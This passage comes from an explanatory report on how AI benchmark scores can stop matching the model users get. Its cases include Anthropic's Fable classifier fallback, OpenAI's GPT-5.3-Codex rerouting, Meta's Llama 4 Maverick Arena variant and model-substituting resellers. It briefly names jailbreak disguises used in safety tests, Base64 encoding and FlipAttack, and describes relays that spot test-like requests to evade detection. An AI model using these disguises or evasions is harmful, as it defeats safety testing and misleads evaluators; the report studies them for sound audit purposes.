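In cybersecurity proper, the same weights gave three different results. Mythos was the strongest model Anthropic had tested. Fable with fallback performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 handled those tasks. When Anthropic set Fable to block flagged requests instead of passing them on, it made no progress. Both Fable set-ups reached customers. The website and apps automatically send flagged requests to Opus. Anthropic's main API blocks them by default, and developers have to opt in to the fallback or build their own. Two people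 could therefore run the same security test on "Claude Fable 5" at the same time, and one could get Opus's results while the other got only refusals.

Artificial Analysis, the testing company, labels such composite systems "with fallback" in its listings, so readers can see that the score belongs to more than one model. But they can't tell from the label what share of their own requests will fall back, and someone who mostly writes security software will get a much worse product than the headline score suggests.

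The composite can also change while Fable's weights stay fixed. Anthropic sends flagged requests to the most recent Opus model, so each new Opus changes the answers to them. The company also said it would keep refining its classifiers, and every refinement moves some requests from one model to the other. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic kept most of the same restrictions but began to allow some searching for software vulnerabilities. The new version number gave testers a reason to repeat their evaluations, but they get no such notice when a classifier is adjusted between releases.

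Safety results have the same weakness. In its launch post, Anthropic reasoned that Fable would be about as aligned as Mythos, meaning about as good at avoiding behaviour such as deceiving users, because the underlying model is the same. That is a fair inference for the 95% of sessions without a fallback. Mowshowitz wanted it verified, since a different name and an awareness of classifiers might affect how the model behaves. He also criticised Anthropic for testing agent safety on Mythos alone. Anthropic did this to separate the model's own responses from the effects of the safeguards, which is sensible for studying the model, but the public uses Fable with its safeguards on.

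### Rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had run into a related problem four months earlier, in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a new model for its programming agent, Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having high capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), dated 5 February, said that automated monitors would look for suspicious activity and that people doing security work "may be impacted by these mitigations".

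According to OpenAI's undated help page *Cyber Safety*, the company rerouted high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cybersecurity skills. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, but acknowledged that its systems might occasionally flag legitimate work or work unrelated to security. Users could report mistakes and regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity.

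At that stage, OpenAI mostly applied the checks to whole accounts, though it planned to check individual requests later. This made a false alarm more disruptive than it was with Fable. A programmer whose account OpenAI had wrongly flagged could lose the newer model for everything, including work on a shopping website. If that programmer had then benchmarked GPT-5.3-Codex against GPT-5.2, they might have tested GPT-5.2 twice and concluded that the upgrade was worthless.

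OpenAI started rerouting requests before it added notices to tell users. When it wrote the help page, only the latest trial version of the command-line program showed these notices, and the company promised to add them to all other Codex products "in the next few days". A user in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quoted a similar promise and accused the company of removing access through "false triggers about cybersecurity". The help page is undated, so it doesn't show how long most users went without a notice.

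In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one affected subscriber wrote that Codex had become slower on the afternoon of 12 February and had a "very different feeling". The subscriber switched on detailed logging and found that the response listed its model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". This is one person's unverified log, but it matches what OpenAI described, and the company confirmed that request logs would show which model responded. The information was therefore available early on to people who knew where to look, but most people have no reason to read logs until something seems wrong.

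OpenAI handles its API differently. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a later page for developers, the company may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity. The forum user quoted an earlier rule under which API requests from a flagged customer would return an error, which a tester can't mistake for an answer from the model.

I think OpenAI deserves less criticism than Anthropic here, because OpenAI appears to have shipped a safeguard before finishing the notices for it, while Anthropic designed its limit to be invisible.

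### Accidents that look the same from outside

Users who complain that a model has got worse usually can't tell a deliberate limit from a fault. Anthropic's September 2025 incident report on three bugs from that summer shows how widely a fault can spread before the company understands it. One bug sent messages to the wrong kind of server, and while it lasted, it affected at least one message from about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Another bug, which began on 25 August and lasted until 2 September for Sonnet 4, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

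In the same report, Anthropic stated that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The hidden limit in Fable had a different purpose, so it did not break that promise. But a customer who had taken the promise to mean that Anthropic would never secretly weaken answers would have been wrong nine months later.

A second report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, followed in April 2026 after weeks of complaints. Anthropic traced them to three changes:

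- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
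- On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short. This made Claude worse at programming, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

Only the loss of old reasoning was strictly an accident. Anthropic made the other two changes deliberately and misjudged the harm they would do. None of the three changed the models' weights or affected the API. A careful outsider who tested the models through the API in early April would therefore have found nothing wrong, and might have told the complaining users they were imagining it.

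OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported no large issue that would explain a steady decline. The Codex team blamed a combination of smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that it still fits into the model's input.

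Such complaints predate these products. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 stupider.

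The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had confused changed behaviour with lost ability. Every number in the first draft's test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so neither was working it out, and the March version scored better only because its usual answer happened to be right. The June version had also begun to put formatting marks around its code. The study counted this code as a failure because it wouldn't run as it stood, though the code inside the marks might have been good.

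I think Narayanan and Kapoor were right about ability, but the study was still useful because customers build on a model's behaviour. Software that ran GPT-4's output directly would have broken in June, whether or not GPT-4 could still program. Their objection is still a good reason for caution whenever a score drops, including in the cases from 2025 and 2026, because a drop alone doesn't show whether the model lost a skill or changed a habit, or whether another model answered the question.

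### What dated versions and model labels can show

Chen and colleagues could compare the two versions of GPT-4 because OpenAI offered them under separate, dated names. A developer promises to keep a dated name tied to one set of weights, but may switch an undated name to new weights whenever it releases them. Using the dated name protects customers against ordinary upgrades and lets testers state exactly which version a score belongs to.

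The promise covers only the weights. Anthropic's API name for Claude Sonnet 4 included a date throughout August 2025 and stayed accurate while the faulty servers produced bad answers. A dated name would not have stopped OpenAI from rerouting a flagged account either, because the name in a request records only which model the customer asked for.

The model field in a response is more informative because it shows which model answered. In the Hacker News user's log, it showed the switch to GPT-5.2. When developers opt in to automatic fallback for Fable, the response also records any fallback. A tester who saves the field with every answer can report the share that came from each model, as Anthropic did with the 20.9% on Terminal-Bench. Checking the field only at the start isn't enough, because a safeguard can trigger mid-task.

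An unexpected name in the field is strong evidence of a switch, because a provider has little reason to invent one. The expected name is much weaker evidence that no switch happened, because the operator's software writes the field, and a reseller passing off a cheaper model can fill in whatever the customer ordered. Even an accurate field names the model, not its configuration, so it wouldn't have shown the shorter reasoning in Claude Code or the added line in its prompt. With the original Fable limit, the field would have correctly read "Fable 5" on every weakened answer.

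## A score earned by a different version: Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI changed how a named model behaved while people were using it. With Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, the best-known test score and the model that people could download belonged to different versions from the first day. The score came from Chatbot Arena, the voting site that Grok 3 had topped two months earlier. Its operators called it LMArena at the time and now call it Arena.

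### How the Arena turns votes into a rating

Visitors choose between two models' answers. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains, the site shows the models' names only after the vote, so brands can't influence it.

Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. The Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a single number for its strength and chooses the numbers that best fit all the votes. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) gives the probability that one model beats another as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their strengths. The Arena rescales the strengths to resemble chess ratings. For models A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the formula becomes

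P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

If A's rating is 100 points higher, A should win 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%, of the battles that don't end in a tie. With a 10-point lead, A should win about 51%.

The rating measures what visitors like. They may prefer an answer because it is correct, but also because it is long, friendly or neatly laid out.

### The version that Meta entered

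Meta released Maverick and a smaller model, Scout, on 5 April 2025, with weights that anyone could download. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), highlighted an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leaderboard listed this version, which Meta did not release, as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta's fine print described it as "optimized for conversationality".

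Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reported that people who tried the downloadable model soon noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the Arena answers. Interconnects' newsletter post *Llama 4* relayed many complaints that the two versions behaved very differently even with Meta's recommended system prompt, so a missing prompt was probably not the explanation.

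LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) described its answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The experimental version fell from second to fifth when the Arena applied "style control", which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. This suggests that these features explained only part of its appeal.

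LMArena then tested the released version, which by 12 April ranked 32nd, far below the second place earned by the earlier version. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* noted that it came behind older competitors, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neighbouring models often had nearly equal scores, so 32nd place sounds worse than it was. The released model was still respectable, ranking 15th of 101 at its release on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks (Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*).

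A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that the version on the Arena was a chat-optimised one that "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He blamed uneven quality on the outside services running the new models, which needed time to get their software right. That may explain some poor early answers, but it doesn't explain why the Arena had a different version.

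When Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left to found his own company, he told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder reported his comments in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

LMArena's operators said Meta had not interpreted the site's policy the way they expected developers to, in a statement that Willison (2025) reprinted. They said Meta should have stated more clearly that it had customised this version to please human voters, and they promised to update their rules.

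Whether Meta broke the existing rules is debatable. The Verge concluded that it had not explicitly broken them. But LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had said the leaderboard would include only models that third parties could use, and nobody outside Meta could download or rent the experimental version. Meta could reply that Llama 4 Maverick was public, and the policy did not say how much a company could customise a model before it counted as a different one.

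Meta did disclose the difference, both in the sentence that gave the score and in the leaderboard label. Willison told The Verge that the second place had impressed him and that he regretted not reading the small print. He said the score was "completely worthless" to him because he could not use the model that had received it.

The score never applied to the version of Maverick that Meta released, because the Arena had tested a different one. Monitoring the released weights for changes would not have revealed the mismatch, since Meta could have kept them identical for years. The chance that users are getting the tested configuration ordinarily starts near 100% and falls over time, but for Maverick it was zero on release day. Running the same test on the released version could reveal the problem, and the Arena did this within a week.

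### Publishing the best of many scores

The experimental version was also one of many that Meta had tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) covers 2 million Arena battles and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. In a sample of battles collected for the study from January to March 2025, it found 27 private variants from Meta, which appeared under anonymous labels shortly before the Llama 4 release. It also found 10 from Google and one from the start-up Reka, but none from academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 if the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images is included.

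The companies could see the results and leave the weaker ones unpublished. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes one unnamed provider that tested 27 variants before making public one model, which ranked second.

Choosing the highest score inflates a rating even if every variant is equally good. Suppose a company enters 27 variants whose true rating is 1300, and chance gives each measured score a typical error (standard error) of 10 points. One variant has about a 2.3% chance of scoring 1320 or more by luck. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

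1 − 0.977^27 ≈ 0.47,

or 47%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is about 1320, so the company can advertise a 20-point gain without having improved anything. The average gain is about 6 points with two variants and 15 with ten.

Twenty points raise the expected win rate only from 50% to 53%, but many models on the leaderboard are that close together. The company could therefore overtake a slightly better rival that submitted only one model. Singh and colleagues got the same result in a simulation. The Bradley-Terry method assumes that the votes are a representative sample of each model's results, and publishing only the luckiest sample breaks that assumption.

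Real variants also differ in quality. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 scores will be about 45 points above the average. Roughly 36 points of that gain are real and 9 are luck. The 36 points show only that the chosen variant is better at winning votes on the Arena, and customers benefit only if the company releases that variant.

Singh and colleagues report the gain in their simulation inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Their experiments on the real Arena are easier to interpret. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling the operators that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the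 other on some benchmarks, scored 1059 and 1097.

The researchers also argued that companies with more models on the site could learn more from its users' questions. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. When they trained a model on 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers disclosed that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

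### The Arena's reply

The Arena's operators published a point-by-point response. Their best objection is that the simulated gains depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed. They estimate that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is plausible. In the calculation above, that corresponds to a typical error of about 5 points instead of 10.

They added that this bias disappears as fresh votes come in. If the first 3,000 votes make a score 11 points too high, another 3,000 unbiased votes of equal weight will roughly halve the excess. New votes therefore correct for luck, but more votes for Meta's experimental version would only have given a more precise rating of a model that nobody could use.

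The operators pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the 17-point difference could be noise. They were right, and Singh and colleagues' point was that a company can benefit from such noise by publishing the higher score.

The operators were also right that ArenaHard is not the Arena. It uses an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 questions, so a large gain there does not prove a similar gain among human voters. The two sides' figures for open models are closer than they look. The operators objected to a share of 8.8% and gave 40.9% instead. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9% of the data) separately from models for which only the weights are public (29.7%), and together these make up 38.6%.

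The reply is less convincing on equal access. According to the operators, any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and larger laboratories submitted more because they built more. They said Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, and noted that their rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But they promised in the same reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers could test several variants, so smaller laboratories may not have known this.

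Singh and colleagues had asked the Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and suggested a limit of three variants per provider at a time. The operators adopted neither proposal, arguing that any substantial gain must come from a better model and that helping companies find their best model is good. That defence assumes the company then releases the model it found, which Meta did not do.

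### Tying a score to a released version in 2026

The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, deal directly with the Maverick problem. A developer normally gets a model listed by publishing its weights or by offering it to the public through an API or a service such as a chatbot. It can also get an early score for a model that people can use only on the Arena, but it must then:

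- promise publicly to release the model elsewhere within two weeks of the score;
- confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release;
- keep the released model accessible to the Arena for at least 30 days.

If the released model differs from the one it tested, the Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. Under these rules, Meta could still have tested its experimental version anonymously, but it could not have kept that version's score on the leaderboard while releasing a different one.

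Since 18 September 2025, the Arena has also marked scores from pre-release votes as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public model. This corrects for lucky scores and may reveal a switch if the released version does noticeably worse. Developers can still test several variants anonymously and withdraw them, but once the Arena begins testing a public model, it will not stop, and it publishes the result.

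The written confirmation is the weak point, because the policy does not explain how the Arena would establish that two versions differ. The Arena can run the released files itself when the weights are public, but for a model behind an API it has to rely on the developer's word or compare answers.

The rules also cover little of the rest of the configuration. The 30 April 2026 edition of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* let the provider choose a system prompt for the test. The current text omits this provision, but it does not require the tested prompt to match the one customers get. In mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* required third-party endpoints to stay unchanged while listed. The current leaderboard accepts models only from their own developers, and the rules do not require the developers' endpoints to stay unchanged.

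The labels have become more exact. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records entries such as "gpt-5.5-xhigh (codex-harness)", which gives the model, its reasoning setting and the program around it. In March 2026 the Arena added a date to the name of an older version of xAI's image generator, so that the undated name referred only to the latest one. It has separate entries for copies of the image model Seedream 4 hosted by another company, because hosting can affect the results. Artificial Analysis takes a similar approach when it labels a score "with fallback".

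Even a precise label can mislead if the system behind it changes. On 12 July 2026 the Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Discarding older votes is sensible if a model's configuration has changed, but the Arena gave no reason in its changelog. People who had relied on the June scores therefore could not tell whether the model had changed or the Arena had found a fault in its own data.

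## Resold access that delivers a different model: the 2026 audit of shadow APIs

Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI each controlled the models they altered. A reseller instead passes its customers' requests to models that other companies run, and the customers can't see which model it chooses. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the term "shadow API" for a service that gives indirect access to official models in places where the developers restrict access. Between September and December 2025, the researchers, who work at the German information security centre CISPA, compared three popular shadow APIs with the official services.

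### Why people buy from resellers

OpenAI doesn't offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic sells only in regions it supports. Researchers in excluded regions may have no official way to test GPT or Claude. Where the models are available, official prices can be too high for students and small laboratories. In 2026, Okta, a login security company, found resellers that advertised discounts of 70–90% and accepted cryptocurrency. The developers' terms forbid customers from reselling their access.

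A steep discount doesn't prove that a reseller delivers a cheaper model, because resellers have several ways to sell the real one at a low price. Poison Claude, a service that Okta examined, had 881 registered users and charged 5–15% of the official price per token, the small unit of text by which developers charge. According to its website, it pools accounts holding promotional credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new customers, and sends each request through one of them. Okta reported that these requests did reach Anthropic's models. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes other resellers that split one subscription among many users, open accounts with stolen credit cards, or sell their customers' requests as training data.

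Substitution can be even more profitable. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models whose input prices in March 2026 ranged from $0.05 to $5.00 per million tokens. A reseller that charged full price for the most expensive model but served the cheapest would keep 99% of what customers paid for input.

### What can happen to a request on the way

The customer's program sends the reseller a model name, a prompt and some settings. The connection is encrypted only as far as the reseller, which decrypts the request, forwards it over a second connection and sends back an answer. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the reseller can rewrite the prompt, override the settings, or send some or all requests to another model. The reseller can also try to recognise requests that look like tests and send only those to the genuine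 model. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) adds that resellers may cut long prompts or answers short. The reseller also controls the model name and token count returned with the answer.

A request may pass through several resellers. Zhang and colleagues found that one service drew on more than 54 suppliers, some of which it openly labelled as reverse-engineered, distilled or degraded. Of the 17 services they identified, 11 ran on OneAPI or similar free software, which presents many suppliers in one format and can reroute requests automatically. So the company a customer pays may not know which model answered either.

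Customers would often struggle to find out whom to complain to, because individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and all 17 often changed suppliers without detailed notice.

### How the researchers found and tested the services

The researchers began with papers accepted in 2024 at two leading conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of these, 2,113 had public code, and 92 of those used language models through an API. Of the 92, 21 had the address of at least one shadow API in their code. The researchers then searched GitHub for these addresses, collected any new ones from the projects they found, and repeated this until they found no more. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers, of which 116 had passed peer review.

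This method finds services that researchers use and mention in public code. It would miss a reseller that serves only businesses, and a service's web address in a repository doesn't prove that the published results came from that service.

The researchers tested three services, which they call A, E and H. All three were popular, open to the public and covered every model the researchers wanted. They requested eight models through each service, for a total of 24 endpoints: three models from OpenAI, three from Google and two from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Where a service offered several grades of a model, as E did, they picked the one labelled official.

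The researchers tested all eight models on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), but only GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-Chat on the medical, legal and safety tests. They ran every test three times and sent the same questions to the official APIs.

### Same name, different answers

On the science tests, service E averaged 2.6 percentage points below the official APIs, service H 6.5 and service A 9.8. Some individual gaps were much larger. On AIME, Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 percentage points lower through A than through Google. With 30 problems and three runs, that is 36 fewer correct answers out of 90.

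The most quoted result comes from MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions based on the US medical licensing exam. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's API but averaged 36.95% through the three resellers. On a legal reasoning test, its accuracy was 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers behind the MedQA figure used the right model but reduced or turned off its reasoning to save money. The fingerprints at all three endpoints (patterns in the answers that help identify a model) still matched Gemini-2.5-flash. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* is therefore probably wrong to present the figure as an example of a reseller switching to a cheaper model.

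Their explanation, a lack of reasoning, may not fully account for the 37% score either. DeepSeek-Chat doesn't reason before answering, yet it got 73% of the same questions right through its official API. The three resellers' scores were also oddly close, at 470, 475 and 466 right answers in the first run. On a question about a woman in labour with major bleeding, all three chose the same wrong option every time. They might have shared a supplier or a bad setting, or the test software might have connected to all three differently from how it connected to the official API. The researchers say the scores alone can't establish the cause.

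Resold access scored as more harmful than official access in some safety tests and less harmful in others. The researchers sent harmful requests disguised in four ways and had another model score the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. When the JailbreakBench requests were disguised in Base64, a computer encoding, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through A and 0.02 through the official API. The claim that resellers can double a model's harmfulness comes from this result, but both scores are close to zero, and a difference of 0.02 is small on 100 requests.

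The gap in the other direction was much larger. Under FlipAttack, which reverses the letters of a request, Gemini-2.5-flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean the resold model is safer, because a model that struggles to read reversed text, or writes worse answers in general, would also score lower.

### The models that the fingerprints pointed to

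Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) had fingerprints that matched a different model from the one requested. Another three (12.50%) matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from the official ones. The other ten matched well.

| Model requested | Closest match | Service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A and E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H |
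| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A and H |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | A and E |

Only four of the 11 mismatches look like the classic fraud, in which a seller replaces a commercial model with a small open one. The apparent substitutes, GLM-4-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, have 7 to 9 billion weights each and are cheap to run. Two more endpoints answered requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with output like that of its non-reasoning model. Service A's names for these models, "deepseek-v3.2-thinking" and "deepseek-v3.2", suggest one model with reasoning on or off, so A or a supplier may have turned off the reasoning without changing the weights. One mismatch pointed to an older DeepSeek version.

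The remaining four pointed to a larger or newer model from the same developer, which a seller trying to cut costs has little reason to supply. They could be fingerprinting errors between closely related models, or careless labelling. Service A could still have profited from its mislabelled Gemini, since it charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini-2.0-flash, more than Google charged for the newer model.

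### How strong the evidence is

The audit gives strong evidence that many of these endpoints behaved differently from the official ones. Besides measuring the score gaps, the researchers tested statistically whether two sets of answers could come from the same source. The test found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons: 19 of 22 for A, 14 for H and 7 for E. On the researchers' own honest endpoints, it raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time, so chance would explain about three of the 40. The test can also miss large changes, as on AIME, where it found no difference for Gemini-2.5-pro through A even though the score had fallen by 40 points.

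The evidence that another model answered is weaker, and its strength varies between endpoints. In the researchers' trials, the fingerprint method wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time. At that rate, it would flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average, but the audit flagged 11. However, the trial endpoints were clean, and a reseller's hidden instructions could make false flags more common.

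Two kinds of evidence make a good case that requests for GPT-4o-mini through H went to a different model. The fingerprint pointed to Qwen2.5-7B, and the endpoint did far worse than the official GPT-4o-mini on AIME. Qwen2.5-7B had the same weakness when tested directly, scoring 3.33% on AIME against 14.44% for the official GPT-4o-mini, although the two were within two points of each other on GPQA.

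The evidence on GPT-5 conflicts. The fingerprints at A and E most closely matched GLM-4-9B, but the two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points lower than GPT-5 on AIME. GPT-5 solves most of those problems, while a model the size of GLM-4-9B would probably fail nearly all of them, as Qwen2.5-7B did. The resellers may have used GLM for some requests and a much stronger model for others, or they may have used a model missing from the fingerprint database, since the method can only return the closest match among the 60 models in that database.

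In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues claimed "concrete evidence of model substitution". In the current version, they describe the fingerprint matches as "evidence consistent with model substitution" and acknowledge that the wider differences don't identify the model. They still use the term "deceptive model claim" for cases where a service sells one model and its fingerprint matches another. If the match is right, the label is false, but the audit doesn't show what any seller intended, and a reseller that trusted a dishonest supplier might not know the label is false.

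The results also don't apply to the other 14 services, which the researchers didn't test. Services A, E and H differed a good deal, so even knowing everything about them wouldn't tell a customer much about a fourth.

Price did not reliably indicate accuracy among the three sellers. E charged about 29% less than the official prices for the OpenAI and Google models and came closest to the official results, while A charged the full price for GPT-5. The researchers found no relation between price and lost accuracy across the 24 endpoints and concluded that paying more offers no protection. That conclusion is too strong, because three sellers are too few to rule out a relation in the wider market.

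### Other counts

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 resellers of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They chose resellers that had an English website and accepted cards or PayPal, whereas most of the services in the CISPA study take Chinese payment apps. For each model, they asked 25 questions five times and compared the answers with fresh ones from the official API. They found different behaviour at 7 of 10 cheap resellers and 2 of 10 that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a link with price is only suggestive. In the worst case, Opus 5 got every question right through the official API and 41% right through the reseller.

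Six services failed both this test and a second one 11 to 18 days later. Others changed, including one that had matched the official GPT-6 Astra but began to answer sometimes that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature and the 2026 Super Bowl hadn't happened yet, and sometimes answered the same questions correctly. A customer would see this pattern if the reseller had started sending part of its traffic to an older model. A single check in the first round would have missed the change.

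Wu and colleagues also found signs of hidden instructions. A question that used 36 input tokens through the official API used about 4,400 through three of the resellers. A long system prompt added along the way would explain the difference, but so would false token counts. One reseller billed customers for the extra tokens. Added instructions alone can make a model much less accurate. In an early trial, Opus answered 6 of 40 questions correctly, then 20 of 40 after the researchers removed an instruction about refusing.

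Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints on six platforms and found 7 that were inconsistent with the official model. In most of these cases, the reseller advertised an expensive commercial model.

BazaarLink Research's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) reports by far the lowest count, with signs of substitution at 10 of 171 endpoints over two weeks in April 2026 and persistent signs at only 2 of the 149 with enough data. BazaarLink does business in this market and offers a tool for testing endpoints, so it gains if buyers think resold access is mostly sound and worth checking. Its method was also cautious, flagging an endpoint only when independent signals agreed, and it made 625 test runs, an average of fewer than four per endpoint. The method caught 17 of 18 substitutions that BazaarLink Research had set up, but the published brief doesn't show how well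 it catches a reseller that switches only some requests.

None of these studies tested a random sample of the market, and they counted different things, so averaging their results would be meaningless. The independent studies all show that the problem is common enough to find by testing a few dozen endpoints, but they don't support the claim that nearly half of all resold models are fake.

### Borrowed credit, misplaced blame and published research

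A bad reseller misleads its customers and can also distort the developer's reputation. Someone who asked medical questions of what these resellers sold as Gemini-2.5-flash would conclude that Google's model was bad at medicine. Conversely, if H really answered requests for GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, its customers gave the smaller model credit for the larger one's answers.

In research, such errors can spread to people who never used a reseller. In the first MedQA run, the official APIs gave scores of 83.8% for Gemini-2.5-flash, 78.9% for GPT-5-mini and 73.2% for DeepSeek-Chat. Through service A, GPT-5-mini scored 79.9%, DeepSeek-Chat 69.8% and Gemini 36.9%. Researchers comparing the models through A would have wrongly reported GPT-5-mini as the best by a wide margin, and repeating the experiment through A would have produced the same error.

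Safety research is vulnerable in the same way. A team that tested FlipAttack on Gemini-2.5-flash through any of the three resellers would have published a harmfulness score about a quarter too low. Readers might then overestimate Google's safeguards or underestimate the attack. A defence tested through a reseller could also appear to work only because the reseller's model was bad at following disguised requests.

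Nobody knows how many published results are wrong. Zhang and colleagues didn't try to reproduce results from any of the 187 papers, which had at least 5,966 citations between them by December 2025. They tested the resellers in late 2025, often long after the original experiments. The suppliers may have changed in between, so a study that used service A in 2024 might have run on the genuine model throughout. Four of the 17 services have since closed, so for some papers nobody can test the endpoint now.

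The researchers did not name the papers. They wrote to the authors privately and described the message as a warning about where their data came from, not an accusation. Most of the authors had no reason to suspect a problem at the time, and no journal or conference rule required them to check.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using the official API wherever possible. Where it isn't possible, they want researchers to publish the endpoint's address and the dates of access, test the endpoint before starting, and repeat a few checks every day or every few thousand requests. They also ask researchers to keep the raw answers so that others can examine them even if the reseller disappears. They suggest that researchers in restricted regions work with co-authors elsewhere who can run the official queries.

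## Testing and proving which model answered

The CISPA researchers' advice to test a resold endpoint before using it is hard to carry out. A tester sees only text, and a language model rarely writes the same text twice because its software picks each token partly at random. An honest reseller and the official API can therefore answer the same question differently, so a single mismatch is almost no evidence of substitution.

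Benchmark scores are one way to check which model answered, but they reduce each answer to right or wrong. Two different models can get the same score, and a model can lose points because of how it formats its answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare the whole pattern of answers instead. Later researchers have mostly built on their test or tried to outperform it.

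### Comparing two sets of answers

The tester first needs a reference, a source of answers they trust to come from the claimed model. This can be a copy of the published weights on the tester's own computer if the model is open, or the developer's official API if it is proprietary. The tester chooses some prompts, such as 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, and collects about ten continuations of each from the reference and another ten from the endpoint being tested, with the same sampling settings.

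The next step is to measure how alike two answers are. Statisticians call such a measure a kernel and write it as k. Gao and colleagues had most success with a simple one, which places two answers to the same prompt side by side and counts the positions where they have the same character or token. From the kernel, the tester computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

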